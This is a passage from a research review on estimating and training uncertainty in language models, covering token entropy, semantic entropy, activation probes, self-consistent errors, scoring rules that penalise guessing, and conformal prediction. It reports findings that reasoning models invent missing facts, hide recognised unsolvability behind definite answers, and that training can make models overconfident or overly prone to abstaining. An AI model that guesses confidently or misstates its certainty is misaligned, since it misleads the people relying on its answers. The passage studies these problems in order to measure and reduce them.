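No one can observe C directly, so they estimated it from the model's internal activations, from its token probabilities, and from how many of ten fresh continuations agreed with the original step. Two open-weight reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1-8B and QwQ-32B, had overall scores between about 0.65 and 0.79. A model can score in this range even if its wording doesn't follow its internal confidence at all. If internal confidence were spread evenly from 0 to 1 and the wording always conveyed 0.5, the average gap would be 0.25 and the score 0.75.

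The correlations are more informative, and they depend heavily on how C is estimated. Across whole reasoning texts, decisive wording correlated at 0.63 with confidence estimated from token probabilities but at only 0.10 with confidence estimated from repeated continuations. A researcher who used only one of these estimates could conclude that the models' wording was fairly faithful or nearly arbitrary, depending on which one they chose.

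Gani and colleagues found that training Llama-3.1-8B on long reasoning texts changed its tone more than its internal confidence. On graduate-level science questions, the decisiveness of its wording fell from 0.80 to 0.46 as it hesitated and corrected itself more, while its internal confidence, estimated from activations, rose slightly from 0.84 to 0.89. The faithfulness score dropped from 0.82 to 0.53. Prompts that ask for faithful wording had helped ordinary chat models in earlier work, but with reasoning models they raised accuracy and barely changed faithfulness.

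The results give a reason not to read "wait, let me check" in a model's reasoning as a sign of real doubt. However, all seven models in the study have open weights, because two of the three estimates require access to a model's internals, and most of the models are small. The results therefore don't show how the wording of current commercial models relates to their internal confidence.

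## Estimating confidence from word probabilities, repeated answers and internal activations

Researchers can look for signs of uncertainty without asking a model how confident it is, by using the probabilities of the tokens in its answer, the agreement among several answers to the same question, or the numbers computed inside the network as it writes. Most of these methods give a score that ranks answers from less to more doubtful. To turn the score into a confidence figure, an analyst needs graded answers to measure how often answers with a given score are correct.

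### Token probabilities

The methods that need the least computation use the token probabilities of a single answer. Multiplying these gives the sequence probability p(y | x), which makes long answers look doubtful merely because they are long. The geometric mean corrects for this, but *SeSE* (2025) points out that the correction assumes uncertainty doesn't depend on length. Many studies report perplexity, which is 1 divided by the geometric mean and so is higher when the model assigned lower probabilities to its own words.

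An average can also hide low confidence in the one token that matters. Suppose a sentence has 20 tokens, 19 with probability 0.99 and the last, a year, with probability 0.30. The geometric mean is 0.93, which is high even though the model was close to guessing the year. Scoring the sentence by its least certain token would expose the year, but it would also flag a harmless choice between "big" and "large".

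Token entropy takes into account all the tokens that could have come next:

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), summed over every possible next token v

Token entropy is near zero when one token has almost all the probability and high when many tokens share it. Its usefulness depends on the temperature. *Dissecting Training-Free Uncertainty Estimation in Multimodal LLMs* (Seifi, Dorovatas and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve open-weight models on questions about images. The models wrote their answers at temperature 0.1, which turns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 into about 0.999999 and 0.000001 and so removes most of the signal. On short answers, the highest token entropy had an AUROC of 0.62 at this setting. When the researchers ran the model a second time at temperature 1 to measure entropy, the AUROC rose to 0.75. Rescaling the stored probabilities wouldn't have been enough, because a different token at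 any step changes all the later probabilities.

Like the sequence probability, token entropy also counts hesitation between two wordings of the same claim as doubt.

### Agreement between repeated answers

Another approach is to ask a model the same question several times, at a temperature above 0, and see how often the answers agree. Xuezhi Wang and colleagues introduced this as self-consistency in 2022, mainly to raise accuracy on reasoning problems. The method selects the most common final answer, and the share of attempts that reached it can serve as a confidence score. Answers are easy to compare when they are numbers or letters, but sentences are harder because two with different wording may mean the same thing.

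Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar addressed this in 2023 with semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues brought to a wider audience in *Nature* in 2024. The software draws a number of answers, often ten. A model trained to detect logical implication then compares them, and two answers go into the same group if each implies the other. If group k holds a share pₖ of the answers, the score is

SE = −Σ pₖ ln pₖ

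Suppose ten answers fall into groups of seven, two and one. The semantic entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) = 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats

A nat is the unit of entropy when it is calculated with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum, 2.30 nats. Entropy also reflects how the minority answers are divided, which the majority share does not. If the ten answers form groups of seven, one, one and one, the majority share is still 70%, but the entropy rises to 0.94. Ten identical answers give 0, whether they are right or wrong.

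The result depends on how many answers the software draws. If the model expresses some meaning 5% of the time, ten draws will miss it in about 60% of cases. *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (2025) approximates the true value with 100 draws per question, which would take too much computation for everyday use.

It also depends on how the software groups the answers. In *From Tokens to Semantics*, a study from the bank BNY, Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026) tested four language models on seven datasets. Among the questions on which a model hallucinated (gave a fabricated or false answer), the share whose sampled answers all fell into one group ranged from 39% on AmbigQA, a set of ambiguous questions, to 99% on a set of financial summaries.

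The summaries behind the 99% figure could still differ, because the software grouped texts whose numerical representations were similar enough. Two summaries that differ only in a company's name can pass such a test. Pawar and colleagues also tried Von Neumann entropy, a graded measure that uses the same similarities without sorting the texts into groups. For GPT-5.4 on the financial summaries, it had an AUROC of 0.75, against 0.49 for ordinary semantic entropy. The summaries therefore differed in informative ways that the grouping had discarded.

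### Scoring one answer with semantic density

Semantic entropy describes the question, not any particular answer. In the 7/2/1 example, a user who happened to receive the odd answer out would see the same 0.80 nats as a user who received the majority answer. Semantic density gives each answer its own score. Cognizant's *Quantifying uncertainty in LLMs with Semantic Density* (2025), an article by one of the method's developers, describes four steps:

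1. Draw a set of reference answers to the same question.
2. Measure how far apart the answers are in meaning.
3. Convert these distances into weights with a kernel function, which gives close meanings more weight than distant ones.
4. Combine the weights into a density, which is high when many reference answers lie close to the one under test.

In the simplest case, the weight is 1 if two answers have the same meaning and 0 otherwise, and every sample counts equally. The answers in the example would then score 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. With graded weights, "in the spring of 1912" would partly support "April 1912".

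Cognizant reports that semantic density beat six other methods on seven models and four question sets. Independent results are less clear. *The Origins of Stochasticity* ranks 16 methods, including semantic density and semantic entropy, by their average results on small Qwen and Llama models. The two best, Deg and EigV, treat the sampled answers as points in a network linked by similarity and measure how strongly the points are connected. Plain sequence probability came third, although it needs only one answer.

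### Ambiguous questions and missing knowledge

A model's answers can vary because the question is ambiguous (aleatoric uncertainty) or because the model lacks the information to answer it (epistemic uncertainty). DNV, a Norwegian risk-assurance company, gives an example of each in *A Practical Guide to Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*. "What should I do if my pig is stuck in a pipe?" could be about an animal or about a pipeline inspection gauge, which oil workers call a pig. A question about the 2025 emission standards for shipping is clear, but a model whose training data ends in 2023 lacks the information to answer it. More data or a search tool can supply missing information, but resolving ambiguity requires asking the user what they meant.

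Sampling does not separate the two because it measures only how much the answers vary. If five of ten answers treat the pig as an animal and five as a gauge, the semantic entropy is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. A model that guesses equally often between two dates also gets 0.69 nats. Every answer about the pig may be right on its own reading, but at least half of the dates are wrong. A rule that blocked answers above 0.5 nats would block both sets. It would also let through the outdated emission standard if the model gave it ten times out of ten, because the entropy would be 0.

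Some methods try to separate a model's lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty) from ambiguity in the question. Pawar and colleagues tested a score meant to isolate epistemic uncertainty. For GPT-5.4, the score's AUROC was within 0.01 of that of ordinary semantic entropy on all seven datasets, including AmbigQA, where the separation should have helped most. DNV describes comparing a small model with a larger one. If only the small model is uncertain, it probably lacks knowledge, and if both are, the question is probably ambiguous. The second inference is weaker, because both models may lack the same fact.

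*The Origins of Stochasticity* argues that the two categories are too coarse and distinguishes uncertainty in the input, the model's parameters, the token probabilities and the decoding process that chooses tokens. Repeating a fixed prompt doesn't measure uncertainty in the input, so some methods also reword the question to see whether the answer changes.

### Probes on internal activations

As a language model processes each token, every layer of its network produces a long list of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier that predicts from these numbers whether an answer is correct. Azaria and Mitchell published an early version in 2023. To build one, researchers have the model answer a set of questions, save its activations, grade the answers and fit the classifier to the grades. The simplest kind is a linear probe:

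p = σ(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights learned from the graded answers and b is a constant. The function σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1, so the output looks like a confidence figure, but its calibration still needs testing. A probe adds almost no computation per answer because the model computes the activations anyway.

*From Signals to Transfer* (Srey, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compared probes trained on 19 kinds of internal signal from open-weight models. Linear probes on raw activations were hard to beat when the training and test questions came from the same dataset, and most of the benefit came from the first 128 to 256 graded answers. Probes trained on grades from a language model discriminated better between correct and incorrect answers than probes trained on grades from a program that counts overlapping words.

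Performance fell when the researchers tested the probes on other datasets, and fell further when the task type also changed, for example from trivia to multiple choice. Larger classifiers generally made the drop worse. Raw activations lost much of their advantage, while some of the more compressed signals, such as the probabilities of the ten most likely tokens, held up better.

A long answer needs more than one score because it can mix true and false claims. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that score every token as the model writes. Claude 4 Sonnet searched the web and labeled the names, dates, citations and similar details in long texts as supported or unsupported, and the probes learned to predict those labels. A stronger version also adds small trainable components, called LoRA adapters, to the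 language model itself. Unlike a linear probe, this version can change what the model writes.

The labels contain errors. A human checker agreed with 84% of the labels in a sample of 50. When the researchers planted false details in Wikipedia passages, the labelling process flagged 81% of the false details but also 16% of the unchanged ones.

On long texts, the best probes caught about 70% of the fabricated details at a setting that also flagged 10% of the genuine ones. Their usefulness depends on how common fabrication is. If 100 of 1,000 details were fabricated, the probe would flag 70 of them along with 90 genuine details, so more than half of its warnings would be false. Obeso and colleagues also used probes to make a model abstain whenever a token's score was too high. When this reduced hallucinations by a meaningful amount, the model also lost about half of its correct answers, and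 they consider the method too unreliable for practical use.

### How the methods compare on the same tasks

Obeso and colleagues tested several methods on the same answers from Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta. The table gives the AUROC for each.

| Method | LongFact (long factual texts) | HealthBench (long medical texts) | TriviaQA (short answers) | MATH (mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
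| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Linear probe | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| LoRA probe | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The probes scored highest on all four test sets, but they were trained on thousands of labelled texts, some from the same sources as the LongFact and TriviaQA tests, while the other methods had no training. HealthBench and MATH are fairer tests because the probes were not trained on either. With a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, the linear probe led on only two of the four sets. Token entropy scored higher on TriviaQA (0.94 against 0.92), and semantic entropy scored marginally higher on MATH.

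The advantage can also disappear on unfamiliar material. Srey and colleagues trained probes on short benchmark questions and applied them to claims in long texts about films, cities, books and other subjects. On average, the best probes did about as well as the best methods that need no training, and some probes did little better than chance on certain subjects. The probes still required less computation, since they needed only one answer while semantic entropy used five.

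Seifi and colleagues directly measured how much computation each method uses, counting an ordinary answer as 1×. Their comparison has no probes, but it includes stated confidence and a related method, P(true), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced in 2022. In P(true), the model is shown its own answer and asked whether it is true or false, and the probability it assigns to "true" is the confidence score. Kernel language entropy is a version of semantic entropy that uses degrees of similarity between answers instead of fixed groups.

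| Method | Cost per answer | AUROC, short answers | AUROC, one-sentence answers | AUROC, long answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 1× | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 |
| Highest token entropy, temperature 0.1 | 1× | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Highest token entropy, temperature 1 | 2× | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| P(true) | 2× | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Semantic entropy, ten samples | 11× | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 |
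| Kernel language entropy, ten samples | 11× | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 |

The best method depends on answer length. For short answers, token entropy at temperature 1 was almost as good as the method that used the most compute. For long ones it was close to useless, because a long answer's correctness depends little on any single token. P(true) improved with model size, and among the largest models it beat kernel language entropy on long answers, 0.76 to 0.72. Using token entropy for short answers and P(true) for longer ones matched the overall AUROC of kernel language entropy, 0.74, at 2× compute.

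An AUROC of 0.74 is modest in practice. Seifi and colleagues also set one threshold for each method and measured how often it led to the right decision, either flagging a wrong answer or passing a correct one. Kernel language entropy was right 70% of the time. A system that never flagged anything would have been right 61% of the time, which was the models' average accuracy.

Pawar and colleagues found similar results for a recent commercial model, GPT-5.4. They tried 13 methods on it, and the best AUROC on each dataset ranged from 0.67 to 0.81. Across all four models they tested, classifiers that combined token probabilities with agreement between answers came first in nearly half of the comparisons. The exact ranking for GPT-5.4 means little, though, because on every dataset the top method's 95% confidence interval overlapped that of at least one other method.

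### Errors that are both consistent and confident

All of these methods have trouble with an error that the model makes every time and with high probability. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, call these self-consistent errors. They took the model's answer at temperature 0, drew 15 more at temperature 0.5, and counted a wrong first answer as a self-consistent error if the other 15 all meant the same thing as it did. They tested how well each method distinguished correct answers from self-consistent errors and from inconsistent ones. The ranges below cover four models and two sets of questions.

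| Method | AUROC, inconsistent errors | AUROC, self-consistent errors |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.65–0.86 | 0.46–0.63 |
| P(true) | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |
| Probe, trained on the same dataset | 0.86–0.96 | 0.75–0.86 |

The result for semantic entropy follows almost by definition, because the researchers selected errors on which the samples agreed. The declines in the other methods are more informative. Even the model's activations distinguish these errors from correct answers less clearly.

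How common such errors are depends on how they are defined. Tan and colleagues tested Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors but as many self-consistent errors or slightly more, so self-consistent errors made up a larger share of their mistakes. *HACK* (2025) considers only hallucinations on questions where the model has the relevant knowledge, and finds that 9% to 43% of them come with high certainty, depending on the model, the prompt and the measure of certainty. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) finds that existing techniques for reducing hallucinations do little against these high-certainty hallucinations.

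Token probabilities can sometimes help identify hallucinations when all the answers agree. Pawar and colleagues found that between 21% and 56% of these hallucinations, depending on the dataset, had lower token uncertainty than the typical correct answer. An uninformative score would put about half of them below that level, so token probabilities did not help on the worst dataset.

A second model helps more. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made self-consistent errors. Tan and colleagues therefore fed one model's answers into another and trained a probe on the second model's activations. For self-consistent errors by Qwen2.5-7B on science questions, a probe on the model itself had an AUROC of 0.83, a probe on Llama-3.1-70B had 0.87, and the two combined had 0.88. A larger Qwen model also reached 0.87, so much of the improvement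 may come from the second model's greater knowledge rather than its different origin.

### What closed interfaces withhold

An outside tester can use only the methods that work with the data the provider supplies. Dobriban distinguishes black-box access, in which a tester sees only the output, from grey-box access, in which the provider also supplies some information such as the output's probability. Open-weight models allow white-box access to everything, including activations. The most powerful models are mostly closed, and their providers offer black-box or limited grey-box access.

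A provider may return some token probabilities but too few for a method to work. Pawar and colleagues requested the five most likely candidates for each token, but GPT-5.4's interface returned only one. Suppose that candidate has probability 0.6. If one other candidate has the remaining 0.4, the entropy is 0.67 nats, but if 40 others have 0.01 each, it is 2.15 nats. A tester who sees only the 0.6 can't tell which entropy is correct.

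If the provider returns no token probabilities, a tester can't compute sequence probability, token entropy or P(true) in its usual form. Without activations, nobody outside the company can train a probe on the model or check the company's claims about its own probe. A tester who has neither can use only the model's stated confidence and repeated sampling. Even with ten samples, the estimated share of answers with each meaning has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. Sampling also fails worst on self-consistent errors, where the model keeps giving the same wrong answer. Probes handle these errors best, but they need the access that providers withhold.

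A tester can partly get around this by feeding the closed model's text into an open model and probing the open one. Obeso and colleagues found that probes on one model typically lost only 0.02 to 0.04 of AUROC when applied to another model's text. But all five models they tested have open weights, and every probe did worse on text from larger models than on text from smaller ones. They suggest that a small model may not contain the knowledge needed to identify a larger model's true statements. The loss would probably be greater for a leading closed model, which likely contains more knowledge than any open model available to check it.

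## Training models to admit uncertainty

Repeated sampling and probes estimate uncertainty in a model that is already trained. Developers can also train a model to decline to answer when it would probably be wrong, or to state a confidence figure that matches its accuracy. The best-known argument for such training is in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech. The paper traces false answers to pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict large amounts of text, and to the way developers test models afterwards, which rewards guessing.

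### Why pretraining produces errors

Kalai and colleagues start from a task that is easier than writing. A system sees a mix of statements, half of them valid and half random but plausible falsehoods, and has to sort them. Any pretrained model can serve as the sorter: a statement counts as valid if the model gives it a probability above 1/E, where E is the number of plausible falsehoods. If V is the number of valid statements, then

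error rate when writing ≥ 2 × error rate when sorting − V/E − δ

The term V/E is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with birthdays, where 364 dates are wrong and one is right. The term δ measures the difference between how often statements above the threshold occur in the training text and in the model's output. Pretraining keeps δ small, because a model that gave those statements too much or too little probability overall could improve its predictions by rescaling. When both terms are small, a pretrained model that is bad at sorting true statements from false ones must also write falsehoods.

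How well a model can tell true statements from errors depends on the kind of fact. A model can learn to recognise spelling errors it has never seen, because spelling follows patterns. Birthdays don't, so if the training text never gives a person's birthday, the model can't tell the right date from the others. The number of facts that appear exactly once in the text can be used to estimate how many are missing from it, an idea that goes back to Alan Turing. If 20% of the birthday facts in the text appear only once, Kalai and colleagues expect a pretrained model to get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. When they asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts.

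The proof assumes that the training text contains no errors. Real text contains many, which should make models err more often. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory, by Kalai and Vempala, counted any statement in the distribution of training documents as a fact, even if it was a widespread misconception. The 2025 version allows any set of statements to count as errors.

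A finished product can still avoid false answers. A program that looks up a fixed list of questions in a database, does sums with a calculator and otherwise replies "I don't know" would never be wrong. The theorem doesn't cover such a program because it applies only to models that fit their training text well, and this one would be a poor model of ordinary text. Later training can also move a model away from that fit, which leaves open why it hasn't removed more of the errors.

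### Why tests reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". An answer with probability p of being correct therefore earns p points on average. Even a random guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, so a developer who selects models by their test scores will tend to select models that guess. Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine, including *Humanity's Last Exam*, graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for abstaining. The tenth, WildBench, uses a model to grade answers on a ten-point scale, but under its instructions "I don't know" may still score lower than a fair answer that contains false details.

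OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), a web article that accompanied the paper, compares two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

| Result on SimpleQA | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 22% | 24% |
| Wrong | 26% | 75% |
| Abstained | 52% | 1% |

o4-mini's accuracy is two percentage points higher than the newer model's, but it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. Deducting as little as 0.05 points for each wrong answer would reverse the ranking. The newer model still isn't reliable when it does answer. It got 22 of every 48 answers right, or 46%, compared with 24% for o4-mini.

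### Scoring with a confidence target

The remedy Kalai and colleagues propose is to choose a confidence target t and state it in the question. A correct answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t). The expected score for answering is then

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

The expected score is positive when p, the chance of being right, is above the target t, and negative when it is below. The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 point at t = 0.5, 3 points at t = 0.75 and 9 points at t = 0.9. The paper gives a penalty of 2 points for t = 0.75, but that would put the break-even point at two thirds. With a target of 0.75, an answer that is 90% likely to be correct earns 0.6 points on average, and one that is 60% likely to be correct loses 0.6.

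Exams for people, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have used such penalties for decades. Researchers had also tried them on language models, but mostly without telling the model. Kalai and colleagues want the instructions to state the target, because if the penalty is hidden, the developer has to guess how cautious the model should be. With a stated target, one model can be the best at every level of caution. A tester can check this without asking for confidence figures, by giving the model the same questions with several targets. As the target rises, the model should answer fewer questions, and the accuracy of its answers should stay above the target. Kalai and colleagues call this behavioural calibration.

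Applying a target of 0.5 to the SimpleQA results gives gpt-5-thinking-mini −4 points per 100 questions and o4-mini −51. A program that always replied "I don't know" would score higher than both. The models were not told about any penalty, so these scores measure their ordinary behaviour, not how well they could adapt to a stated rule.

### Objections to penalties

Models trained to admit uncertainty may become useless by declining too many questions. *Teaching LLMs to Abstain via Fine-Grained Semantic Confidence Reward* (2025) warns that existing methods can make models abstain from questions they could have answered. The scoring rule discourages this, since declining a question the model has a 90% chance of answering correctly forgoes 0.6 points at a target of 0.75. The stated goal of *CalibraRL* (2026), a training method for systems that answer from supplied documents, is to discourage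 both wrong answers and unnecessary abstention. In OpenAI's comparison on SimpleQA, the newer model abstained on 51 more questions per hundred, and gave 49 fewer wrong answers and only 2 fewer correct ones. But these are different models, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of abstaining. SimpleQA is also hard enough that most guesses fail, so the same caution would give up more correct answers on easier questions.

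Penalties also make grading errors more harmful. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain* (2026) notes that a grading program may mark a valid answer wrong because its wording is not on the reference list. If the grader rejects a share e of correct answers, answering improves the expected score only when p(1 − e) exceeds the target t. With a target of 0.9 and a grader that rejects 10% of correct answers, even a model that is certain to be right gains nothing on average by answering rather than abstaining, so high targets need very accurate graders.

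Kalai and colleagues concede that three categories (correct, wrong and "I don't know") are crude. A date that is off by one day receives the same penalty as a dangerous dose, and a long biography with a single false detail counts as an error. The ideal penalty would reflect the harm an error would do in each use, which the designers of a general benchmark can't know. They reply that even a somewhat arbitrary target is fair if the instructions state it, and that three categories are better than two.

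Under the proposal, the penalty gives a model a reason to abstain whenever p, its probability of being correct, is below the threshold t. But the model still has to estimate p, and better grading can't remove that limit.

### Tests that penalise wrong answers in 2026

*Nature* published a peer-reviewed version of the argument, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), in May. Leaderboards rarely include hallucination tests, so Kalai and colleagues suggest adding "open rubric" versions of existing tests, which state the penalty for a wrong answer. OpenAI released code, described in *Reproducing the experiments*, that runs SimpleQA with and without a stated penalty and scores the answers at several penalty levels.

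Other researchers have used this idea. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) tests commercial products that search a set of documents before answering. A wrong answer loses 4 points, so answering raises the expected score only when confidence is above 80%. The products aren't given this rule, because the test is meant to measure how they behave as sold. *I-CALM* (2026) instead puts the payoffs in the prompt to change a model's behavior without retraining it. ConfidenceBench, by ffrench-Constant and colleagues, ranks models by Brier score, which also penalizes a confident error more than a hesitant one.

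The ten benchmarks in the 2025 survey, which Kalai and colleagues most wanted to change, include none of these tests. OpenAI's article cites the company's Model Spec, its published rules for model behaviour, under which expressing uncertainty is better than confidently giving information that may be wrong. OpenAI also published the SimpleQA figures above in its GPT-5 system card. Publishing error rates makes guessing visible, but it doesn't show that the company penalises wrong answers in training.

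### How later training changes calibration

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on human preferences. People compare pairs of answers, and training makes the kind they prefer more likely. This can distort the model's probabilities even if people always prefer the better answer. Suppose a pretrained model gives option A a probability of 0.7 and option B 0.3, and A is correct on 70% of such questions. If A earns a higher average reward than B, the model gets the most reward by choosing A every time. Training then pushes A's probability towards 1, although A is still correct only 70% of the time. Pretraining penalises this mismatch, but a reward that depends only on the chosen answer does not. Charts from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4, which Kalai and colleagues reprint, show that the model's probabilities on multiple-choice questions matched its accuracy well before reinforcement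 learning and less well afterwards.

Training on human preferences can also make a model's wording overconfident. If people prefer answers that sound confident, training will reward confidence whether or not the answers are correct. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri et al., 2025) cites several studies in which models became overconfident after reinforcement learning. It also cites Tian et al., who found that after preference training, a model's stated confidence was better calibrated than its token probabilities. Training may therefore not damage both measures equally.

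The effect on abstention is more mixed. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets that include unanswerable questions, such as how much of a drug to give a dog when the dose is per kilogram and the user hasn't stated the dog's weight. It also followed Tülu 3, a family of open models, through its stages of training. Training the model to imitate sample answers, and then training it on preferences, mostly raised the share of unanswerable questions on which it abstained. The main exception was questions that lacked a necessary detail, where abstention fell sharply during the imitation stage. A final stage of reinforcement learning, which rewarded answers that a program could verify as correct, lowered abstention.

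Training for long reasoning had a similar effect. Two reasoning models abstained 24% less on average than the ordinary models they were built from. They abstained less even in mathematics, the subject of much of their training. Kirichenko and colleagues had removed necessary information from some of the problems, and the models often invented it. The models' written reasoning sometimes expressed doubt before a definite final answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) similarly reports that reasoning models register internally that a problem has no solution but don't say so.

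In AbstentionBench, a prompt describing when to abstain helped both kinds of model without making them much more likely to refuse answerable questions. Larger models did hardly any better than small ones. But the tested systems date from the period of GPT-4o and o1, and another language model judged which responses counted as abstaining. Its judgements agreed with human ones 88% of the time. Reasoning training does not necessarily suppress abstention. The model that declined 52% of the SimpleQA questions is a reasoning model, as is o4-mini, which declined 1%.

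### Rewards that pay for calibration

Damani and colleagues change the reward itself. Their model writes out its reasoning, gives an answer and states a confidence figure s. With c equal to 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

R = c − (s − c)²

This is the usual point for correctness minus the squared error that the Brier score measures. If the answer is correct with probability p, the expected reward is

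p − [(s − p)² + p(1 − p)] = p² − (s − p)²

When the model reports s = p, the last term is zero and the expected reward is p². Since p² rises with p, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, the expected reward is 0.36 when the model states 60% confidence and 0.20 when it states 100%.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the squared error alone, the honest 60% answer would score −0.24, while a deliberately absurd answer with a confidence of 0 would score 0. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier methods, which rewarded only calibration, could encourage such absurd answers. Not every proper scoring rule can replace the squared error. If the full reward used logarithmic loss instead, the honest 60% answer would score about −0.07, again less than the absurd one.

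The reward R is closely related to the confidence targets. Suppose a system answers whenever s exceeds a target t, and a tester rescales the points so that a correct answer earns 1 − t and a wrong one loses t. Averaged over all targets from 0 to 1, a correct answer earns s − s²/2 and a wrong one loses s²/2, which is half of R in each case. Training on R therefore prepares a model for every target and lets whoever uses s decide when the system should abstain.

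Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open-weight model, on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from two paragraphs. They removed one or both of those paragraphs from two thirds of the examples so that the model would often lack the facts it needed. The table also shows the model's average results on six other question sets, including trivia, science and mathematics.

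| Training | HotpotQA accuracy | HotpotQA ECE | Accuracy, six other sets | ECE, six other sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| The same, with a second model trained to judge confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness minus squared confidence error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The model trained only for correctness was wrong on 37% of the HotpotQA questions and had an ECE of 0.37 and an AUROC of 0.50, as it would if it stated almost complete confidence in every answer. The new reward cut the ECE to 0.03 and raised the AUROC to 0.69, while accuracy fell by about one percentage point. Most of the gain came from the reward rather than the extra reasoning about uncertainty. With the reward but without that reasoning, the ECE was 0.09, whereas adding the reasoning to the model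 trained only for correctness lowered its ECE only to 0.34.

On unfamiliar question sets, the method still did better than the alternatives, but its ECE was seven times as high as on HotpotQA. The model also sometimes gave high confidence to several contradictory answers to the same question. In a second experiment, which trained the model on mathematics, the ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10 on mathematics and from 0.49 to 0.25 on unfamiliar sets. A variant first trained to imitate written analyses of uncertainty lowered the ECE on the unfamiliar sets to 0.18, but its accuracy there dropped to 43.8%, below the untrained model's 47.8%. All these results come from one model with 7 billion parameters.

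### What a model learns about its own accuracy

In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) offer a possible reason for the weaker results on unfamiliar questions. They trained ten small open-weight models to predict, before answering, their chance of getting a multiple-choice question right. The questions covered science, medicine and arithmetic, with different topics for training and testing. Before training, the models' stated confidence had almost no correlation with their accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation between predicted and true accuracy averaged 0.73, though part of the gain may come from reading the prediction with a probe instead of asking for it in words.

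Yax and colleagues then asked what the predictions followed. Besides accuracy, which they define as the probability the model gives to the correct option, they computed the consistency of its answers:

consistency = 1 − H / ln M

Here H is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the M options. If a model puts 97% on one of four options and 1% on each of the others, its consistency is 0.88 whether or not the favoured option is correct. Its accuracy is 0.97 if that option is correct and 0.01 if it isn't.

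On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, the predictions followed accuracy more closely than consistency. For Qwen3.5-9B, the correlation was 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical questions from new specialties, the correlation was higher with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). Models trained on arithmetic also followed consistency when tested on science or medicine. The further a question was from the training data, the more the prediction resembled consistency.

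The difference matters most for confident errors. On the medical questions, Qwen3.5-9B never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the level of random guessing, although its true accuracy on many questions was close to zero because it kept choosing the same wrong option. Yax and colleagues suggest that a false belief and a true one can produce the same internal signal. If so, introspection could not tell them apart. Their evidence is limited to small models answering multiple-choice questions without written reasoning, and the models could no longer answer questions once trained to predict their accuracy. But the evidence fits the earlier finding that probes detect some self-consistent errors when their training and test questions come from the same dataset.

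Calibration training should therefore reduce guessing more than it reduces consistent mistakes. In the example, with a confidence target of 0.75, a model that used its consistency of 0.88 as its confidence would give the wrong answer and lose 3 points nearly every time the question came up. Training on graded answers from the intended task may correct such errors for similar questions. For unfamiliar questions, the correction has to come from outside the model, such as from a source document or a second model that doesn't make the same mistake.

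## Error guarantees from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction guarantees a limit on how often answers will be wrong, which the confidence figures and scores described so far do not. It takes any score, good or bad, and uses past graded cases to find a threshold that keeps the average error rate on new cases at or below a chosen level. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and Glenn Shafer set out the theory in a 2005 book, and researchers have since adapted it to generated text. The guarantee is mathematically proven and needs no assumptions about how the model works, but meeting it can mean deleting most of an answer or not answering at all.

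### Split conformal prediction

The usual version is split conformal prediction, which keeps the graded cases separate from the data used to train the model and the score. It is easiest to follow for multiple-choice questions:

1. Collect n graded cases that played no part in training. These are the calibration set.
2. Give each case a nonconformity score, which is higher the worse the model's output fits the correct answer. A simple choice is 1 minus the probability that the model gave to the correct option.
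3. Choose a tolerated error rate α and compute k = (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.
4. Take the k-th smallest score as the threshold.
5. For a new question, return every option whose score is at or below the threshold.

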